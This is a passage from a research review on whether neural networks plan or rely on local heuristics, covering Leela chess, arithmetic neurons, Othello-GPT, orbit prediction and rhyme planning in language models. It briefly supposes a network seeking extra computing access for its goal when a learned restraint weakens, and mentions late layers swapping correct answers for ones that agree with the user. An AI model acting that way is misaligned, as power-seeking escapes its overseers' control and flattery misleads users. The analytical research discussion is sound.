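### The value head prefers the winning move

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move Leela chooses. This doesn't establish that Leela had already identified the right move when it chose another. To make the comparison, the researchers had to play each move and run the network on the resulting position, which amounts to a one-move search outside the network.

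When the value head evaluates only the puzzle position, its output doesn't show that the player is winning. On average, it estimates a 21.6 percent chance of a win, a 42.1 percent chance of a draw and a 36.3 percent chance of a loss. After the right move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6 percent.

The lower estimate is consistent with the moves Leela is likely to play. In theory, the value V of a position s under a given way of playing is

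V(s) = Σ P(m) · V(s after m),

which weights the value after each move m by the probability of playing it. Applying this formula to Leela's own probabilities gives a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the value head's 21.6 percent. The two outputs therefore largely agree on the puzzle position. The conflict is between the policy head's final choice and a solution that information elsewhere in the network supports.

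### A preference for safe play

In 87.3 percent of the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in more than three quarters the right move gives check. Leela chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's last layers apply a learned preference for safe play.

To measure such preferences, they borrowed concepts such as king safety and threats from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, which calculates a score for each with handwritten formulas. For a concept c, they calculated how much each layer's move probabilities would change the score on average:

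preference = Σ P(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, the late layers increasingly favored moves that protect Leela's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on moves that attack the opponent's king or create threats against the opponent.

This shift could accompany the override without causing it, so the researchers tested its effect by steering the network's activations. They calculated which change in the activations would most increase the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed in the opposite direction at layer 13. With the setting that worked best on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.5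 percent.

The steering change was large, about half the average size of the activations at that layer, but random changes tested in the same way had much less effect. A more serious alternative explanation is that steering just makes Leela more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. With the same setting, Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without steering, so steering must do more than restore answers that appeared at an earlier layer and were then lost.

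Sandmann and colleagues examined this possibility and found that concepts that distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves from other moves tended to work better for steering, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicts, and the concept for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction the most. Steering as early as layer 2 also recovered many forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the resulting gain in the right move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. This suggests that early steering mostly weakened the override instead of strengthening the solution beforehand.

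There is fairly good evidence that a preference for safe play helps cause the override, though nobody has traced the mechanism behind it. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on only one network. Lin and colleagues provide some independent support from their newer network. In one position, it assigns a probability of 28.8 percent to an immediate checkmate and 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to the defensive role of one of its pawns.

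### Whether training asked for the wrong move

Leela is trained to match search results rather than to solve puzzles, so its final layer would be working as trained if the search also favored the quiet move in these positions. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. Layer 13 was closer to the search results than the final output was in 77.5 percent of puzzles.

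On puzzles that Leela solves, the final layer usually helps. The median probability of the right move rises from 47 percent at layer 13 to 80 percent at the output, and layer 13 is closer to the training target than the output in only 7.3 percent of cases. The final layer also contributes much of Leela's playing strength. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the preference for safe play is sensible in the positions Leela trained on, but that Leela also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

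This would make the preference similar to a habit, since it usually helps the network win but persists where it makes the network lose. However, the experiments don't establish that the preference works without predicting consequences. Judging the opponent's threats may itself require some look-ahead, and the conflict could then be between predictions of the player's attack and the opponent's. To settle this, researchers would need to trace how the last layers calculate what counts as safe.

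The external search corrects most of these errors. If the search can examine only one position, the engine plays the policy head's first choice and fails every forgotten puzzle by definition. As the search examines more positions, the share of these puzzles the engine solves rises quickly.

| Positions the search may examine | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 13 |
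|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The whole engine can therefore use planning to correct a mistake that its network would make alone, but a network that acts directly on its own output lacks this correction. Sandmann and colleagues point to reports of similar overrides in language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but the late layers replace it, for instance with one that agrees with the user.

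### A planner that does not decide

In the forgotten puzzles, cutting the entry in L12H12 lowers the right move's probability further even when Leela already plays the wrong move. Look-ahead passes the usual test of whether a plan influences behavior, but the preference for safe play affects the output more. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a plan determines what the network does, since a circuit that plans may be active and causally important without doing so.

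Whether look-ahead or the preferences that can override it determine the network's move can also depend on the position. In the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, the network's final choice matched its look-ahead, so those experiments could not have revealed a conflict between the two influences. Finding out which one determines an action requires cases where they would lead to different actions.

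The same problem would arise with power-seeking. Suppose researchers found that a network predicts how access to more computers would help it reach its goal. If the network then sought that access, the prediction might be the reason, but a learned habit might have produced the same action without the prediction. If the network did not seek access, a learned restraint might be overriding the prediction, and the network could seek access in situations where that restraint was weaker.

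## Competence built from many local rules

Leela's preference for safe play looks like a heuristic, but nobody has traced how the network computes it. To show that a network relies on heuristics, researchers have to identify individual rules inside it, show that these rules together produce most of its behavior, and show that removing a rule hurts performance mainly in the cases that rule covers. Failing to find planning isn't enough, because they might have looked in the wrong place.

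The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from simple arithmetic and from predicting legal moves in Othello. Neither task requires choosing actions for their consequences, so the alternative to a collection of rules is a compact general algorithm, such as column addition, rather than planning. They still show what a collection of rules looks like inside a network and how well it can perform.

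### Arithmetic from overlapping patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, a small model that reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. With operands up to 300, it gets 97 percent of additions right but only 84 percent of multiplications.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Each neuron raises or lowers the scores of particular outputs depending on how strongly it activates. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

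Many neurons show simple patterns when their activation is plotted against the two operands. Some respond when the result falls in a particular range, others when a number leaves a particular remainder when divided or has a particular digit in a given place. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

The table shows how four rules could together identify the answer to 226 − 68, so no single neuron has to. The first rule comes from the neuron just described. The other three are invented examples of types the researchers found, and all the scores are invented.

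| Rule about the result | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Every rule also favors wrong answers, but only 158 satisfies all four. A network can apply some of these rules without first computing the answer. For instance, the result must be even because both operands are even.

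Deleting any one of the four rules would leave 158 tied with another number. The real model has many more rules, which overlap, so it should lose only some of its accuracy when one is deleted. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

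In a second experiment, they used the operands and the correct result to predict which rules each problem would need, then deleted the neurons for those rules. This did far more damage than deleting the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, deleting 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because they used the rules to predict correctly where the damage would occur.

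On average, the problems the model got wrong matched more rule neurons than the problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. For instance, a neuron that responds to most even numbers might miss a few, or add too little to the correct answer's score.

The researchers assigned 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, but their standard was fairly loose. A neuron qualified if the rule predicted at least 60 percent of the problems that activated it most, and it could qualify for several rules. The rules are therefore approximate descriptions, and people chose their categories by looking at the patterns.

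Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more algorithmic account of how GPT-J, one of Nikankin and colleagues' four models, adds numbers. They found that it represents numbers as points on a helix. Its middle layers combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers read the answer from that. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler network that learned only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a single circle, numbers close to the right answer also score highly, so the network uses several circles at different frequencies.

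The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism. A number's remainder corresponds to a position on a circle, so a neuron that responds to a remainder could be reading it from a helix. Nikankin and colleagues also regard periodic features as part of a broader mechanism. Other findings fit a general procedure better. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work that attributes off-by-one errors in long additions to noise in the signal for carrying a digit. Such errors suggest a single procedure running imprecisely more than a missing rule. For ordinary language models, there is strong evidence that local rules contribute, but whether they replace any general method is still disputed.

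### Rules that keep track of a board

In Othello, players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped pieces change color. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from records of random legal games. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction is illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time.

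*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that Othello-GPT keeps a representation of the board. Two-layer probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, got linear probes to work by having them classify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. In a follow-up by Nanda and two colleagues, such probes were more than 99 percent accurate from the end of layer 4 onward. Editing the representation changed the network's predicted moves, which shows that the network uses it.

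*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that the network updates this board using many local rules, rather than a short general procedure as a person would. One of these rules is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This is often right, but it is wrong in some positions, and later layers then have to correct the board.

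The researchers found similar rules for predicting legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns of pieces, each at a particular place on the board, can make a move legal. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2 percent of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Other neurons respond mainly to how far play has progressed, which helps because corner and edge moves are more often legal later in the game.

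Deleting one pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 had a small effect, lowering the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average and changing the probability of other moves by about 0.03 percent. Deleting one in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 percent, so last-layer pattern neurons seem to suppress legal moves. The researchers suspect that this suppression helps the network spread its predictions evenly over all legal moves, as its training on random games requires.

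Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the rules more systematically in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activations. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. The researchers then deleted the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with 7.9 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

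The damage is specific but incomplete, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) disproved one theory of how neurons compute which pieces have flipped, and took this as possible mild evidence that single neurons don't implement the rules. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues could not rule out that the network has a compact algorithm in addition to its rules.

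The network can both represent the board and rely on local rules, because the rules are how it computes the board. Many rules in the early layers jointly fill in one board, and many rules in the later layers use that board to find legal moves. When Singh and colleagues erased the directions that a linear probe used, a newly trained probe did no better than chance, which is evidence that the rules share a single board.

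One reader of the 2024 analysis objected that a compact algorithm might not have been available to the transformer. A person updates the board after every move, but a transformer has a limited number of layers. If its later layers work out the board after the tenth move, its earlier layers can't use that result to process the eleventh. The rules might therefore reflect the transformer's limits more than a general tendency of training to produce heuristics. The Sokoban network doesn't have this limit, because its memory carries over from one move to the next.

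Researchers call Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that the term can mean either a representation of the current state or a model that predicts what will happen next. Planning needs the second kind. A network could represent every piece on the board correctly without working out what any move would lead to.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

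A network that predicts very well may not have learned the underlying law. Kepler's description of planetary orbits as ellipses made accurate predictions possible. Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's description did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

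They trained the network on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little more to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that already organized its predictions around masses and distances should have learned this easily.

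To see what law the predictions implied, the researchers trained the network on forces from a larger set of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit the data. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the test itself could detect the law.

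Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for different tasks. The evidence for rules is weaker here than in the arithmetic and Othello studies, because nobody identified the rules inside the network. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when predictions are merely inaccurate, so five formulas need not correspond to five rules.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation. Vafa and colleagues' network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens stood for neighboring positions. Liu and colleagues found that the network had learned only a distorted map of space, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate. They trained new networks on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each network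 could use.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions seems to have learned Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse and continuing it, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the one that saw two. The evidence for what each network learned comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the networks use the quantities the probes detected. But it shows why failing to find one expected mechanism is poor evidence that a network relies on a collection of heuristics. A network without Newton's law may have another general method, though fitting ellipses would probably fail if a second star disturbed the orbit.

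Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks by training them further to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had apparently kept the distinctions that mattered for their original task and dropped others.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Predicting orbits is a single task, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that such an agent must have learned how its environment behaves.

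The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent sees the complete state and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal can be a series of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such series. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

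Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to another particular state. The theorem guarantees that someone who only observes the agent's choices can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for n = 11, 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

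The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time, and the door then closes again. A researcher asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and lets it succeed in one of two ways, either by the door opening at most r times or by it opening more than r times. The agent's first move, a step left or right, commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't influence whether a pull opens the door, so it should choose the more likely outcome.

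When r is 50, a perfect agent bets on "more than 50", and when r is 90, it bets on "at most 90". If the researcher raises r one step at a time, the agent switches its bet at 70, which reveals the lever's probability. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. By repeating the procedure for every action and state, the researcher can build a complete model of the environment without access to the agent's activations.

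Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

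The theorem doesn't conflict with Vafa and colleagues' results because it doesn't apply to the orbit network, which pursues no goals. It also doesn't apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly while its choices contain no useful information about the transition probabilities.

More importantly, Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model when it acts. An agent could look up the best action for every goal and history in a table, without predicting anything. We could still use the lever questions to extract an accurate model from the table, but only whoever filled it in needed to know how the environment works.

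A complete table would be far too large for any realistic agent, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length. A network must therefore choose its actions in a more compact way. It could make predictions with a learned model, or perhaps use a large collection of overlapping rules. The theorem sets a minimum on what a capable agent must know, but it doesn't establish whether the agent plans.

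### Telling rules from limited planning

Patchy errors, many small contributions to each answer, and failure outside familiar patterns all suggest that a network relies on a collection of rules. None of them excludes planning, because a planner may search only a few moves ahead, have gaps in its model of the environment, or evaluate outcomes by rules of thumb.

Networks that rely on local rules and networks that plan can both make scattered errors. Llama3-8B can solve one problem and fail a similar one because its rules support the correct answer less strongly. A planner with an incomplete model of its environment will also fail in scattered places, and Leela fails some puzzles even though its look-ahead has found the solution. It is more informative to test what the errors depend on. A planner that can't look far enough ahead should fail more often as the required plan gets longer, and extra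 time to think may help. However, improvement with extra time isn't decisive evidence of planning, since rules that pass information from square to square can also benefit from it.

Finding that many small components contribute to a behavior is the least useful sign for telling planning from learned habit. The Sokoban network builds its routes with kernels that each move information by one square, yet those routes guide its play. A planner made of neural-network parts may therefore look like a collection of local rules when its parts are examined individually. Researchers can learn more from ablation if they check how far the damage spreads. Deleting a local rule should mostly affect the situations that the rule covers, while deleting a prediction that a planner relies on, such as what a lever does, should affect every plan that involves the lever, including plans the network has never needed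 before.

A limited planner will also fail in unfamiliar situations if it can't predict what a new object does or if the plan is too long for it, as happens with the Sokoban network on large boards. But it should handle new combinations of things whose effects it can predict. The lever test from the key-and-door example can check this if the agent has already learned, in separate levels, that the lever opens the door and that it can walk through open doors. A collection of rules would pass only if one of them happened to cover the combination.

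## Planning ahead and improvising in language models

Language models write one token at a time and can't go back to change what they have written. To complete a rhyming couplet, a model can improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it can plan, choosing a rhyme first and then writing a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

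In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, plans its rhymes or improvises them. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise. When they suppressed the "rabbit" representation there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

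### Sparse features and circuits

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. One such network, a transcoder, imitates an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. It takes the MLP's input h and computes a long list of features z, from which it predicts the MLP's output:

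z = f(W₁h + b₁)

predicted output = W₂z + b₂.

Training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Training also keeps almost all features at zero for any given text, so each active feature is more likely to represent one recognizable thing. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features and traced which features activated which others. In the couplet's circuit, the word "it" activates features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which later raise the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

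Such a circuit describes the imitation, which doesn't match the real model perfectly, so the researchers treated each circuit as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the real model. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In one test, researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promote the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. This is the best evidence that the model chooses earlier words to lead to its rhyme, because a model that improvised would not use the "rabbit" features until the end of the line.

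When the researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a sensible line that no longer rhymes. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some of the features.

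### Why predicting a later word is not enough

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model has a representation that causes it to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, this would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" probably doesn't shape the word before it. The model would have recalled a fact early, which requires no planning in the ordinary sense.

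A probe that predicts later words is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its next outputs, even though the model can compute each number as it outputs it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also require a causal effect on the words leading up to the planned one. A feature counts as planning if it favors a later word and if suppressing it early removes that word, changes the next word, and changes at least one other word before the planned one. They label a case "can't say" if the planned word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

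This test is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect. It requires the words in between to change but does not check whether the original words prepared for the planned one. Suppressing a feature that matters for some other reason could also change the text that follows.

Nainani and colleagues applied their test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test, and the features that favored "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Some features in the circuit responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must", and "habit" fits both. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised the rhyme from these cues.

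The same model sometimes plans when it writes code. The researchers examined 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. One problem asks for a list of pairs sorted by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. The model's solution has a comma after the list's name, which is useful only if an instruction about how to sort follows it. When the model was about to write that comma, a feature that favored the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test.

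In another problem, suppressing a feature for the "2" in n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 made the model replace the formula with a recursive calculation that gave wrong answers. The model improvised on other similar problems and sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

These examples have another possible explanation. The sorting problem asks for the second element, so the feature for "1" might represent the instruction rather than a plan to write the number. Suppressing it would then be like hiding the cheese from the maze network.

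### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in a simpler setting, where the form of one word depends on the next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

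The smaller models sometimes failed even when they knew the word. In a similar task with "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers found features for the planned word that were active before the model wrote the article. When they set these features to zero in examples the model got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in examples the model got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article. Multiplying random features didn't improve performance.

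A feature for "accountant" might also favor "an" directly, without a separate step that selects the article. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. The researchers reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible.

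The evidence for backward planning is good here, but the plan covers only two words, and couplets require a longer one. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. In the larger models, the circuit mostly looks like improvisation. When the second line is nearly finished, "near end of line" features cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

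To test for planning, the researchers steered the models by weakening the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The largest models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then steered the model toward the new rhyme again and had it finish each line. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing it, but it did so about equally often with either line.

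The models showed signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific rhyming word shortly before the word was due, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers added such features to models continuing children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word. Few of the outputs were also coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, although larger models produced such outputs more often.

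Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model learns from finished text, so even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", it predicts the next word from text that already has the correct "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan.

### Twenty-three models and one line break

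*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. It reports implicit planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write out, in all 23 open models tested. These models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and included the Qwen-3 family.

They steered with differences between average activations instead of training transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged activations over 85 first lines, either at the last word or at the line break. They then added 1.5 times the difference between two families' averages at a single token and let the model write the second line. After the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward "-ight". In most models, steering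 at the last word produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word of the second line and had the model finish it without seeing the first line. All the models supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, and they did about as well on lines written under steering. The words in the middle of the line therefore make the rhyme more likely by themselves. Maar and colleagues also found that steering toward a different answer to a question changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

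The regeneration test could still overstate planning, because a line's subject affects which rhymes are likely. A line about the moon is more likely to end in "night" or "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering toward a new rhyme partly controls for this because the first line stays the same, but a vector averaged from lines about light and night could also encode some of their meaning.

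Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models hold information about the rhyme and whether they use it there. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, simple probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. But a model could hold that information at the line break without using it.

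Activation patching showed that this is usually what happens. The researchers took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations at one token from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line ended in the other line's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer. Each figure comes from 100 lines based on the same five pairs.

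| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break for the rhyme. The other models keep attending to the last word of the first line while they write. In Gemma, patching that word in the early layers changes the rhyme, but this stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Replacing one layer's activations at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching these heads alone changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time.

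### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of steering method explains little of the disagreement over where the plan is. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment on the largest model in each family with steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues and found the same pattern. Maar and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since they could steer every model at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

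The studies mainly differ in what they count as planning.

| Study | Evidence about the later word | Evidence about the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature favors it | Suppressing the feature early changes them |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes it | The same representation makes them suit the later word |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme | They make the rhyme more likely without the first line |
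| Ma and Rui | Patching at one token changes the rhyme | None required |

If steering at the last word of a line changes the rhyme, that is weak evidence of planning. The vector may make the model treat "sick" as if it were "pain", and a model that improvised would then also rhyme with "pain" at the end of the next line. A change in the rhyme from steering at the line break is more informative, because there is no word there to rhyme with.

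Ma and Rui's results show that the other models don't depend on a copy of the rhyme at the line break. They don't rule out backward planning, because a model could look back at the last word of the first line throughout the second line and use its sound to choose words that lead to a rhyme.

The harder disagreement is over whether the middle of the line leads to the rhyme. Differences between models can't fully explain it, since Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, as did Maar and colleagues. But their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered toward the new rhyme again while the model finished the couplet, so a strong effect from the rhyme features could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes a small contribution easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen also steered with selected sound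 features, and their method for finding these features missed many, while an average over whole activations captures more.

Both results are compatible with weak planning that mostly begins late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. In four couplets, patching these heads alone reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering on the model's preference between two continuations. The heads usually made a significant difference only toward the end of the second line. This looks more like planning a short phrase, such as the "in the night" that Hanna and Ameisen found, than composing a whole line around its last word.

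### Smaller and larger models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyming word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines, but the effect lasted for only that word, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

Jacopin may have picked the wrong features, because the search favored ones that make a model output a word immediately. A further experiment avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that, with the methods used, Lindsey and colleagues' result doesn't extend to models this small, but doesn't take this as evidence against it.

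Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also found some evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot couplet. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions of activations at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", then converted the original and edited versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

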